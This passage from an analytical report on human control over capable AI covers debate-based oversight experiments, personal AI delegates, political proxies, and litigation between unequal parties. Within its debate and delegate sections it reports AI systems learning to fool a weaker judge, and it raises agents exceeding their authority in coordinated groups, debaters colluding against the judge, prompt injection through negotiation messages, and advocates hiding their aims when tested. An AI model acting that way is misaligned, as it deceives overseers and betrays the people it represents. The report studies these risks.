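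*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. By this definition, people could stay in control of their food supply or their health without directly controlling the AI systems involved. They would still need accurate information about how things were going and the ability to change their goals. The paper warns that this information can be biased, too coarse or too late.

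A track record lets people estimate how often a system makes routine mistakes much sooner than how often it causes rare disasters. If a system decides a million benefits claims a year, auditors can recheck a random sample and soon have a good estimate of its error rate. But after n trials without a failure, people can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To be that confident that a system causes a catastrophe less than once a century, they would need about 300 years of records without one.

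Rost sees two further problems with track records when the capability gap is radical. The system's decisions may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without them. The system may also understand the measures of its success well enough to shape them, even without dishonesty. For example, a system told to shorten hospital waiting lists might persuade patients not to join them, and only the system might know whether those patients were better off. Rost thinks Raz offers the most promising defence of AI authority, but that these problems weaken it as the gap grows.

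In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by experts, even good ones. He rejected "guardianship", the idea, as old as Plato, that people with superior knowledge and virtue should govern, because no group had ever shown that it had enough of either. He also argued that many political choices depend on values and acceptable risks, on which technical experts have no special authority. Dahl did not object to relying on experts as long as people kept the final say, as a patient does when she asks a surgeon to operate.

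AI could weaken Dahl's point about knowledge, because an AI system might know more than everybody else about how to reach a given goal. But that knowledge would not settle which goal to choose. For example, how much income young workers should give up to keep pensioners comfortable depends partly on what people owe one another, which data alone cannot settle. Defenders of AI rule might reply that a sufficiently capable system could reason better about morality too. People would still need a way to distinguish better moral reasoning from values the system had picked up from its developers.

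Another reply is that being right doesn't give anyone the right to rule. David Estlund makes this point in *Democratic Authority* (2008), and Rost uses it against the claim that capability alone could justify an AI government. A neighbour who manages money brilliantly has no right to take over the pensioner's bank account, even if the pensioner would end up richer. Rost doubts that Hélène Landemore's defence of democracy would help as much. Landemore argues that diverse groups can make better decisions than the most able individuals, but her argument concerns minds of broadly the same kind.

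The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further than Dahl. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could become cruel tomorrow and the slave has to watch his moods. By this standard a perfectly benevolent AI government would still dominate people if they had no effective control over it. When a human institution dominates people, they can narrow its powers or replace its officials. Rost argues that neither remedy would work if the domination came from the capability gap itself.

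This doesn't follow from capability alone, because a highly capable system may have no power over people. A system that knew everything about pensions but could only send written advice to a committee couldn't cut anybody's income. It would gain that power if the committee could no longer judge its advice and approved whatever it proposed. Rost makes the same point about the judges in Wisconsin, who could treat the program as an adviser because they could still reach their own decisions. So whether an adviser dominates people depends on what happens when they reject its advice, and on whether they ever have good enough grounds to reject it.

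Critics also think Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that a large enough group of citizens could always combine against any individual, so everyone is always subject to somebody's power. If he is right, a capable AI system would not be the first thing to make people unfree in Pettit's sense. But millions of people would have to agree to act together to form a hostile majority, and many of them would know the victim or worry about being next, whereas one AI system with control of the payments could act alone. Even somebody who rejects Pettit's definition of freedom has reason to prefer being subject to the power of a potential majority over being subject to that of such a system.

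### Several AI systems checking one another

Rost acknowledges that his results might differ if several AI systems with different goals checked one another. Government would no longer depend on one system, and people might regain some control by siding with one system against another, but they would have to know which one to support.

Researchers have worked on a version of this problem since 2018, when Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose one system claims that a pension reform will save money and the other denies it. The second might challenge the first system's assumption about how many people will work past 67. The argument could then narrow to a single employment figure, which the judge could look up without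 understanding the rest.

Debate works only if it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that mathematicians have proved guarantees for some forms of debate, even against much stronger opponents, but only under idealised assumptions. Experiments are needed to test whether judges do better after hearing debates in practice.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the most encouraging early results. Judges answered questions about a science-fiction story that only the AI debaters could read. The debaters could show the judges short quotations, which a program checked against the story. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. They scored 78% after hearing a single adviser, which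 the researchers had assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

These judges lacked information rather than ability, since anyone could have answered the questions by reading the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested nine kinds of task, including mathematics and science questions on which judges and debaters had the same information. AI judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on every task. But when judges had all the information, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. When the single adviser chose which answer to defend, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. A pensioner with only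 one trusted AI system might also struggle to tell when its advice is wrong.

Later experiments have tested when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI system solve programming and logic problems while another criticised its answers, and a weaker system judged whether each answer was correct. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker systems, judges scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with the critic than when they heard only the solver. The score counts right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Judges in those pairings also accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges often repeated the critic's objections without checking them.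 Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that a weaker judge still has to check the critic's objections.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether debate still works when AI systems learn from the judge's verdicts. Systems trained this way often learn to please the judge rather than to be right. The researchers trained a system on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the system learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the known correct answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%.

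The critic also learned to fool the judge by writing longer criticisms. It won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, but these left less room for careful explanation. People have a similar weakness, since AI out-persuaded expert debaters largely by making more claims in the same time. A parliament that listened to rival AI advisers would probably need strict rules on how much each could say, and somebody would have to choose those rules.

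*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for voters. It used claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. About half of the 507 participants began with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily have been due to chance.

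| Task and judges | Without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions (2024), human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Story questions (2024), AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Science claims (2026), human judges | 41% in the debate group, 51% in the adviser group | 49% | 58% |
| Science claims (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 84–85% | 77% | 79% |
| Science claims (2026), GPT-5.2 as judge | 85% | Not tested | 90% |

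Random guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6% is a modest result. The debate group also started about ten points below the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. Confident judges were right more often, however. Only about a quarter of judges, including some who later discussed the debate in groups, were at least 85% confident after it, and 75% of those were right. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy on average. These findings suggest that many citizens voting separately could judge AI advisers better than one citizen could, even if none of them was an expert.

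Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to do worse after it, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger AI judges still scored far higher than the people because they already knew more about the subjects. But the results are evidence against a popular plan in which people supervise a weak AI system, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. If debate makes some weaker judges less accurate, each step could add errors.

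Several copies of one system also make a poor committee. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to start with true or false beliefs and had them discuss each debate. In panels of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 26% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the right one 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, most clearly in groups of seven. A government that bought all its AI advisers from one company might therefore get little independent advice, even if it had many advisers.

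Debate could fail completely if the systems cooperated against the judge. The experiments give debaters opposite sides and reward only the winner, but systems that govern a country would interact repeatedly and might gain more by supporting each other. In 2026, agents run by leading AI developers exceeded the authority people had given them, sometimes in coordinated groups. People would need to keep the systems' incentives opposed and inspect their communications, and both tasks become harder as the systems become more capable.

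The researchers could measure accuracy in all these experiments because they already knew the right answers, which nobody does for a pension reform. The capability gaps were also fairly small. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four games in which one AI system oversees another. Debate worked best of the four, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. The evidence supports the claim that rival AI systems can help people judge work they could not judge alone, and so keep some gaps bounded, but it does not yet support relying on this help when the gap is enormous.

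### Who authorises the representative

Someone has to choose which AI systems take part in a debate, what they debate and who judges. The systems need authorisation in Pitkin's sense, however well they perform. Voters could authorise an AI system in a referendum or through their parliament, for a limited task and time. Rost's imagined system has such a mandate.

Renewing the mandate would be a real decision only if voters could refuse without serious harm. Suppose an AI system runs a country's pension payments for 20 years. The officials who used to do the work retire, and no one trains replacements. Voters who dislike the system can legally dismiss it, but pensions might then stop for months. The country could remain able to replace the system by paying human staff to stay in practice or by having a rival system ready. Either would look like a waste of money in every year that the first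 system worked well.

Nobody votes on the values and instructions that companies give their AI systems, or on how quickly they develop those systems. In November 2025, *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2025). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that Amodei was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. It adds that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety.

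An opinion piece in the conservative outlet Townhall argues that no one should have elected AI companies. It argues that voters would block most new technology out of fear, and that the companies already answer to their customers and to a government that is meant to regulate the effects of their products. It also distinguishes legitimacy from competence, arguing that voting lets people consent to power and remove it, while an economy depends on competence.

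This is a reasonable defence of letting companies develop products without a referendum on each one. But customers have influence in proportion to what they spend, and a pensioner who never buys an AI subscription can still suffer from what the companies build. Townhall also accepts that democracy belongs in deciding "who holds power and how far that power reaches". A company that writes the instructions for a system that sets pensions would hold a great deal of that power, unlike one that sells a spreadsheet program, so by Townhall's own standard voters should decide whether to allow it.

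## Giving each person a capable AI advocate

Each person could have her own AI delegate, as capable as the ones that work for her bank, her landlord and the government, rather than sharing one AI system that represents everybody. A pensioner would not have to understand insurance contracts or monetary policy, because her delegate would understand them as well as any other delegate. Even an enormous gap in capability between people and AI systems might then do her little harm.

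### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known version of this idea is in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that whatever strategy an AI system with its own aims could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence that, like money, people can use for whatever they later decide they want.

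The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts the player who has it, so the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could put a cross anywhere and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

Suppose AI systems with their own aims hold 1% of the world's resources and people hold the other 99%. If the systems discover a way to turn their 1% into more, people's AI advocates can do the same with each 1% that people own. People should then end up with about 99% of the influence over the future, even though none of them could have thought of the strategy.

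Christiano proposes the assumption for use in arguing that a particular kind of AI would be safe, and treats making it true as a research goal, but does not claim that it is true. It requires at least that the delegates are aligned with the people they act for, that they are about as capable as their rivals, and that people start with a share worth keeping.

The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, objected in the comments that people make many mistakes, and that a delegate that defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than a rival with no user. If the pensioner wants to make a bad investment, her delegate must either let her and fall behind its rivals, or overrule her, in which case she no longer controls it.

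Christiano replied that the delegate would follow broader wishes than that. Its task would be to get her resources she can use as she likes and to keep her in control of them. Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that the narrow reading made the delegates sound safe and the broad one made them sound competitive. Christiano said he meant what people would want on reflection, and that the narrow examples described systems used in training, which would not have to outperform their supervisors.

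I think this answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves most of the original problem unsolved. On reflection, the pensioner might want something very different from what she wants now, and she would have to trust her delegate to tell her what that is. Christiano himself worries that people will give their resources to badly aligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### When one side has the better delegate

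Researchers have begun to test what happens when delegates of unequal quality bargain with each other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The two sides had up to 30 rounds to agree.

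OpenAI's o3 bargained best in both roles, and its much older GPT-3.5 bargained worst. Among six sizes of a single model, the larger versions got better deals. But the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. Changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. One possible reason is that the seller knew what the product had cost. If so, a better delegate would help the pensioner less than she might hope, because it would still lack information that the shop has.

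Some delegates also served their own side badly. They spent more than the buyer's budget or agreed to pay more than the retail price. Delegates with large budgets settled sooner, despite instructions to get the lowest price they could, so buyers with less to spend got bigger discounts. The whole market was simulated.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in December 2025, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and which of their belongings they wanted to sell. Each employee received $100 to spend and a delegate based on Claude. The delegates then posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals in an office chat system without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which a delegate bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.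 The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

The company also ran three other versions of the market but did not carry out their deals. In two of the four runs, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus rather than Haiku |
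|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Chance that an item sold | 7 percentage points higher, possibly by chance |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, possibly by chance |
| Perceived fairness, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

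These differences are not small, given a median price of $12 and a mean of about $20. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Telling a delegate to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more, but mostly because they started with higher asking prices.

People with the weaker delegate showed little sign of noticing. Participants saw their results from all four runs without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus, the stronger model, and 11 preferred Haiku's. The sample is too small to rule out that they noticed a difference. But they could compare several versions of their own deals side by side, which a pensioner buying insurance can't do.

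The participants were volunteers at an AI company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic had not tried to make the market very competitive. A business that wanted to exploit weak delegates might gain much more than $2 or $3 per deal. The price estimates also cover only completed deals, so they may overstate the value of Opus's bargaining skill if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

Other simulations suggest that a more capable model is not always a better bargainer. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), AI models negotiated the price of a house, sometimes with one side in a weak position, such as a buyer with a growing family and no other house to consider. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, often captured all the available gain as the seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when the situation favoured it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between firms in a supply chain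 and found that a buyer does not necessarily get more by using a more capable model. When the profit to be divided tripled, the strongest model's split stayed fairly stable, while the smaller models gave the buyer a larger share.

This is mildly reassuring for the pensioner, because a very capable delegate working for her insurer might settle for a fair split. But the insurer would have to remain content with that, and it would have an obvious reason to switch if a rival supplier offered a delegate that took more.

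### How small losses add up

Suppose the pensioner's delegate negotiates 500 purchases a year at an average price of $20, for a total of $10,000. If a weaker model costs her $2.45 on each, as in Project Deal, she pays $1,225 more a year, or about 12%, and she might never see a deal that looked unfair. Over 20 years the extra comes to $24,500, or nearly $33,000 if she could have invested it at 3%.

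Losses compound when someone keeps trading with the same money. If a woman who buys and resells furniture does 1% worse in each of 100 successive deals, she ends up with 37% of what she could have had.

Most shops charge everybody the same price, so the pensioner would lose much less than this today. But shops have fixed prices partly because haggling takes up people's time, and delegates can haggle while taking up almost none of it. Negotiated deals could therefore become much more common.

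Businesses wouldn't necessarily have better delegates. Training a model is extremely expensive, but the developer can spread that cost over millions of ordinary users as easily as over thousands of companies. The pensioner and her insurer might well use the same model. The insurer would still have records of millions of earlier negotiations, and could learn from them which customers give in. The pensioner's delegate could match this only if it also learned from other customers' negotiations, which would mean sharing details of their finances.

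### AI proxies in politics

Some people would like AI delegates to act for citizens in voting, where money is not supposed to buy more influence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes how this might work. A proxy would learn a pensioner's views from her past votes and its conversations with her. It would then predict her answer to each new question and consult her only when it was unsure. She could also have it guess her answer and then correct it, which would show both of them how often it needed to check with her.

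At first the proxy might only advise a person how to vote. Later it could vote on her behalf, perhaps on hundreds of questions a year, including some with more choices than yes or no. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would sit in a legislature, where they would debate and amend laws and consult the people they represent on the issues those people care about most. AI Frontiers argues that this could help people whom elections serve badly, such as those who lack the time to vote and minorities who are outnumbered in every district. Proxies could even represent children and future generations.

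The proxies would sometimes be wrong, and the effect would depend heavily on whether their mistakes favored one side. Suppose 51% of citizens support a law. If 5% of proxies on each side vote against their principals' wishes, the law still passes with 50.9%. If only supporters' proxies make mistakes, at the same rate, it fails with about 48.5%. Each supporter's proxy would still have been right 95% of the time, so few supporters would have reason to complain. A developer whose model had a slight political bias could therefore decide close votes without intending to.

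Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object to proxies even if they work well. They accept that politicians often represent people poorly and that accurate proxies could offer some benefits of direct democracy for very little effort, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they argue that predicting what people want helps with only some of the six things democracy is supposed to do, which are to affirm that citizens are equals, let them authorise those in power and hold them to account, give them a chance to take part in public life, help opponents live together, let people change their minds by meeting those who disagree, and draw on what many different people know.

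Taking part has value that a citizen can't get by sending somebody else, just as she can't get fit by sending somebody else to the gym. Proxies that extrapolate from a survey treat people's views as fixed. Their developers could have them ask again later, but this would not replace the experience of arguing with a neighbour and coming to see his side. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that a debate among proxies would produce the information and new ideas that human politics does. Copies of a few models might not differ as much as the people they represent.

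Defenders of proxies can reply that most citizens do little of this now. The pensioner votes every few years and has never spoken to her member of parliament, so a proxy that asked her about ten issues a year might involve her more than the present system does. AI Frontiers adds that people already leave most public decisions to institutions they can't follow in detail. But it also raises the concern that people could lose the habit of politics, and says they would probably not accept AI passing all the laws while they forgot how democracy works.

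The reply is strongest if the proxy helps her take part rather than taking part for her. Even people who find meetings tedious also have a practical reason to stay in the habit of politics, because people who haven't talked to one another about politics in years would struggle to unite against an abusive government.

Lazar and Manuali also argue that losers need a reason to accept the result. Everybody can understand a majority vote and see how it came out, but nobody can inspect how an AI model turned thousands of opinions into a compromise. This is a strong objection to letting a model write the final decision. It has less force against proxies that each cast one vote, because officials could count those votes in the ordinary way and each citizen could check how her own proxy voted. The losers might still suspect that somebody had tampered with other people's proxies, and would have no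 easy way to find out.

Lazar and Manuali would rather use AI in the informal discussion around politics. It could explain a government website to someone who struggles with the national language, or help people choose what to read instead of leaving that choice to a social media company. Citizens would still make the decisions, though an assistant they consulted every day could sway their opinions.

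### Whose side the delegate is on

A delegate can be excellent at bargaining or politics and still work partly for somebody else. The company that trains it decides how it treats the people it represents, and can give millions of delegates the same bias. Whoever pays for it may want something in return. If insurers pay the developer a commission, a free delegate might recommend a policy that costs the pensioner $60 more than the best one, and like the people whom Haiku represented, she would have little reason to notice. A government could give everyone a delegate instead, but she would then rely on the state for help in disputes with it.

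The power to alter a delegate matters as much as the power to design it. A developer can usually change a model overnight, so five years of good service is limited evidence of how a delegate will act tomorrow. The other side in a negotiation may also be able to influence the delegate, because it has to read their messages. Anthropic warns that these could contain hidden instructions or trick the delegate into revealing private information, such as the most its user is willing to pay.

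The businesses on the other side may also refuse to deal with her delegate. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how websites use technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits to keep AI agents out. American law on this developed in response to simpler programs. In 2000, a court stopped an auction-comparison site from sending automated visitors that made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In Amazon's current case against the AI company Perplexity, Pattison and colleagues see a rule emerging under which an agent needs the website's permission as well as the user's. Such a rule would let a shop admit only the delegates that bargain badly.

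Pattison and colleagues propose that anybody entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through a delegate. The delegate would have to identify itself and say whom it worked for, and the website would have to disclose how it treats delegates. Websites could still block delegates to prevent concrete harm, using the least restrictive means that works. This seems a sensible rule for access, and without something like it the other two conditions hardly matter. But it does not ensure that a delegate is loyal to the person it works for.

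Users would struggle to check their delegates' loyalty themselves, partly because it is hard to judge an agent more capable than oneself. Project Deal suggests a better method. Its participants barely noticed their losses, but the researchers found them by comparing 782 deals and checking what the same items fetched under different models. A consumer organisation could similarly send many delegates to buy identical products and publish the results. It would not need to understand how the delegates bargained, so for ordinary purchases the gap could stay bounded even if the delegates were far more capable than the people checking them. The method would work much less well for a lawsuit or a pension reform, which nobody can repeat.

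Giving each person an AI advocate could also fail if AI systems had aims of their own. An advocate could hide those aims by behaving well whenever it suspected a test, or side with an insurer's advocate against the pensioner it was supposed to represent. If the systems served only a few people, whoever controlled the main developers could turn millions of advocates against their users at once, and the users who had come to depend on them most would be the least able to resist.

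### What equal access would leave unequal

Suppose these problems were solved and everybody had a loyal delegate of the same quality. The pensioner would no longer lose money because she was tired, shy, badly informed or unable to pay a professional. Pattison and colleagues point out that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now help mainly the wealthy, and that delegates could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and handle paperwork for everyone else. Educated people might lose much of the advantage they now have in dealing with banks and government offices.

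How well she did in a negotiation would still depend on what each side could do without the other. Suppose she would pay at most £1,000 a month for a flat, because the next best one is damp, and another tenant has offered the landlord £900. Two equally skilled delegates might split the difference and agree on £950. If nobody else wanted the flat and the landlord would accept £600, the same delegates would agree on £800, which is £150 less because the landlord has a worse alternative, with no change in the delegates' skill.

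Differences in wealth would also remain, and could grow. Even if Christiano's assumption is true, it lets people keep roughly the share they started with, so somebody who owns almost nothing would keep almost nothing. It also concerns parties that are equally willing to save for the long run, but people need to spend money to live. Suppose the pensioner and an AI system with its own aims start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year. She spends 4% of her wealth each year on living costs, and the system reinvests everything. After 30 years she would hold about 24% of their combined wealth, even though her delegate had invested just as well as the system. Christiano accepts that AI systems that care more about the long run may gain an advantage, but expects this to happen only once.

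Delegates could make up for some of this by helping people to act together. Ten thousand tenants of one landlord rarely organise, because finding one another and agreeing on demands takes months. Their delegates might do both in an afternoon. The tenants would then have more bargaining power, because the landlord could not replace them all as easily as one. Delegates could organise a general strike just as easily, but it would achieve little once AI did most of the work.

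## Courts and the enforcement of law against stronger parties

A pensioner who thinks her bank has overcharged her can sue it, and the judge is supposed to apply the same rules to both. Even if her lawyer is as good as the bank's, the bank may still have the better chance because it regularly litigates similar cases and she doesn't.

### Why frequent litigants do better

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Galanter divided litigants into repeat players, who fight many similar cases, and one-shotters, who usually go to court once. Insurers, landlords and prosecutors are repeat players, while accident victims and divorcing spouses are usually one-shotters. Repeat players write the contract before any dispute begins and keep the records they may need later. They employ specialists and get to know the court staff. In one small claims court, the clerk arranged his calendar around the litigants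 who used the court most, and seemed more willing to believe a creditor he knew than a debtor he had never met.

Frequent litigants can also take risks that would frighten someone with a single case. Suppose 1,000 customers each claim £20,000 from an insurer, and each has an even chance of winning. If every case went to trial, the insurer would expect to pay £10 million, and 19 times in 20 the total would fall between about £9.4 million and £10.6 million. A pensioner with one of these claims would get either £20,000 or nothing at trial. If she can't afford to end up with nothing, she might settle for £7,000. If all the customers did the same, the insurer would pay £3 million less than it would expect to pay at trial.

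The insurer can also influence the law by choosing which cases reach a judge. Perhaps 50 of the customers have such sympathetic stories that a judge might condemn the insurer's whole practice. The insurer pays those 50 in full, which costs £500,000 more than it would have expected to pay them, and goes to trial against people with weak cases. If the resulting rulings cut the other 950 customers' chances of winning from a half to a quarter, the insurer saves £4.75 million on their claims. The pensioner has no comparable reason to turn down full payment so that strangers can benefit from a better precedent.

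Galanter cites a 1966 study of American car dealers, who could sue manufacturers under a law requiring good faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its future dealings. It could also settle with dealers who had strong cases and appeal against those with weak ones. This produced a series of rulings that favoured manufacturers.

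Being a repeat player is different from being rich. A homeless man whom the police keep arresting for drunkenness is in court often and gains nothing from it, while a wealthy defendant may be there for the first time. One-shotters have one advantage, since they can fight as hard as they like without worrying about the next case.

### What the win rates show

American trial courts mostly fit Galanter's account. He cites a study of 7,900 civil cases in three cities. Businesses and government bodies brought almost six in ten of the cases, and individuals were the defendants in two-thirds. The organisations won more often than individuals who sued, and settled and lost less often. In other trial-court research described in *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, governments did best, followed by businesses and then individuals.

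The gap between the parties is largest when one of them doesn't turn up. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, where data existed, American courts had decided more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits for the collector by default, usually because the defendant never responded. Fewer than 10% of defendants had a lawyer. Many defendants probably owed the money, so the default rate doesn't measure injustice, but nobody checked the claims against those who didn't respond.

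The evidence from higher courts is more mixed. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (1987) examined 5,904 cases from 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970 and found that stronger parties had a generally small advantage. Songer, Sheehan and Haire's *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* found that well-resourced repeat players were much more likely to win in the federal courts of appeals between 1925 and 1988. But *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties*, which covers 36 years of the US Supreme Court, found that richer litigants had no consistent advantage and that the justices' changing ideology mattered more.

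The US government's record in the Supreme Court shows how hard win rates are to interpret. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, hardly more than the two-thirds that appellants win in general. When defending a lower-court victory, it won 56% of cases in the mid-1960s, although the party in that position usually loses. This is partly because the government appealed only about a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. A high win rate can therefore result from choosing cases well, even if judges show no favouritism. Win rates can also leave out a great deal, because they exclude cases that settle.

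A critical reply published 25 years later, *A Classic at 25*, argues that success in court explains relatively little of why the "haves" do so well in life. Most of the pensioner's dealings with her bank never reach a judge. But repeat players sometimes use the courts to keep disputes away from judges. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax that AT&T had charged a couple for a phone it advertised as free. AT&T's standard contract required customers to bring their complaints individually to a private arbitrator. AT&T won five to four, and the ruling let businesses across the country block class actions over sums too small for anyone to pursue alone.

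### If everyone had a capable lawyer

AI lawyers could help people most in cases where they now have no lawyer. In an experiment published in 2001, Carroll Seron and colleagues randomly offered free lawyers to poor tenants in New York's housing court. The court ruled against 22% of tenants with a lawyer and 51% of those without. In *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer and Songer combined statistics with interviews of more than 60 appeals judges. They found that parties who litigate often hire better lawyers, and that these lawyers add to their success independently of their other advantages. An AI delegate that cost a few pounds could remove much of the advantage that comes from having better lawyers.

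Cheaper legal help would also make small claims worth bringing. A 60% chance of recovering £400 is worth £240 on average, so the claim is worth pursuing for £20 but not for £1,000. Many small claims together can put pressure on a large company. Law firms used online advertising to recruit Amazon customers and filed more than 75,000 arbitration demands against the company. Amazon's own terms made it responsible for the filing fees, which ran to tens of millions of dollars. In 2021 it dropped the arbitration requirement and let customers sue.

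However, the other side would have cheap lawyers too. A debt collector that now ignores debts under £500 could sue over £5. In a large case, each side might file 10,000 pages to match the other, without changing either side's chance of winning. Judges' time would become scarce. If filings rose tenfold and the number of judges stayed the same, each case would get a tenth of the attention it gets now, unless the courts used AI to read the filings.

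Even if its customers had equally good lawyers, the insurer could still spread its risks and choose which cases might set precedents. Galanter thought the most promising reform was to organise weaker parties into groups that could act as repeat players. Delegates working for 1,000 customers could do this by insuring each customer against losing and taking the strongest case to trial. That customer might still prefer a generous private offer from the insurer, and a delegate loyal only to her would advise her to take it, so the group would need a way to compensate her for refusing.

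### Judges who cannot check what they are told

Lawyers' arguments help a court only if the judge can tell good ones from bad. In *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 Wisconsin case that Rost uses in his legitimacy test, the judges could not fully assess COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and is much simpler than the AI considered in this report. Eric Loomis, charged in connection with a drive-by shooting, denied taking part but admitted lesser offences, including fleeing from the police. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his COMPAS score. Loomis appealed, partly because the program's method was secret and he could not challenge how it had weighed his answers.

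The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, finding that the judge had relied on other evidence and would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers.

Although COMPAS's method was secret, outsiders could test it by checking whether the people it scored committed new crimes. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid did so in 2018 with records from Florida, and found that its predictions were right about 65% of the time. Small groups of untrained people recruited online, who saw only a short description of each defendant, were right 67% of the time. These results limited how much better than judges the program could be. No later event can show whether a judge read a contract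 correctly, so an AI system's argument about what the contract means might be much harder to check than a prediction about crime.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes three roles that AI agents may have in the legal system. They become subjects of law in practice when they act, because their actions either comply with it or break it. They use law when they make contracts or bring claims, perhaps through people they hire. They also produce and enforce law. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and some American judges have used AI to research and draft opinions.

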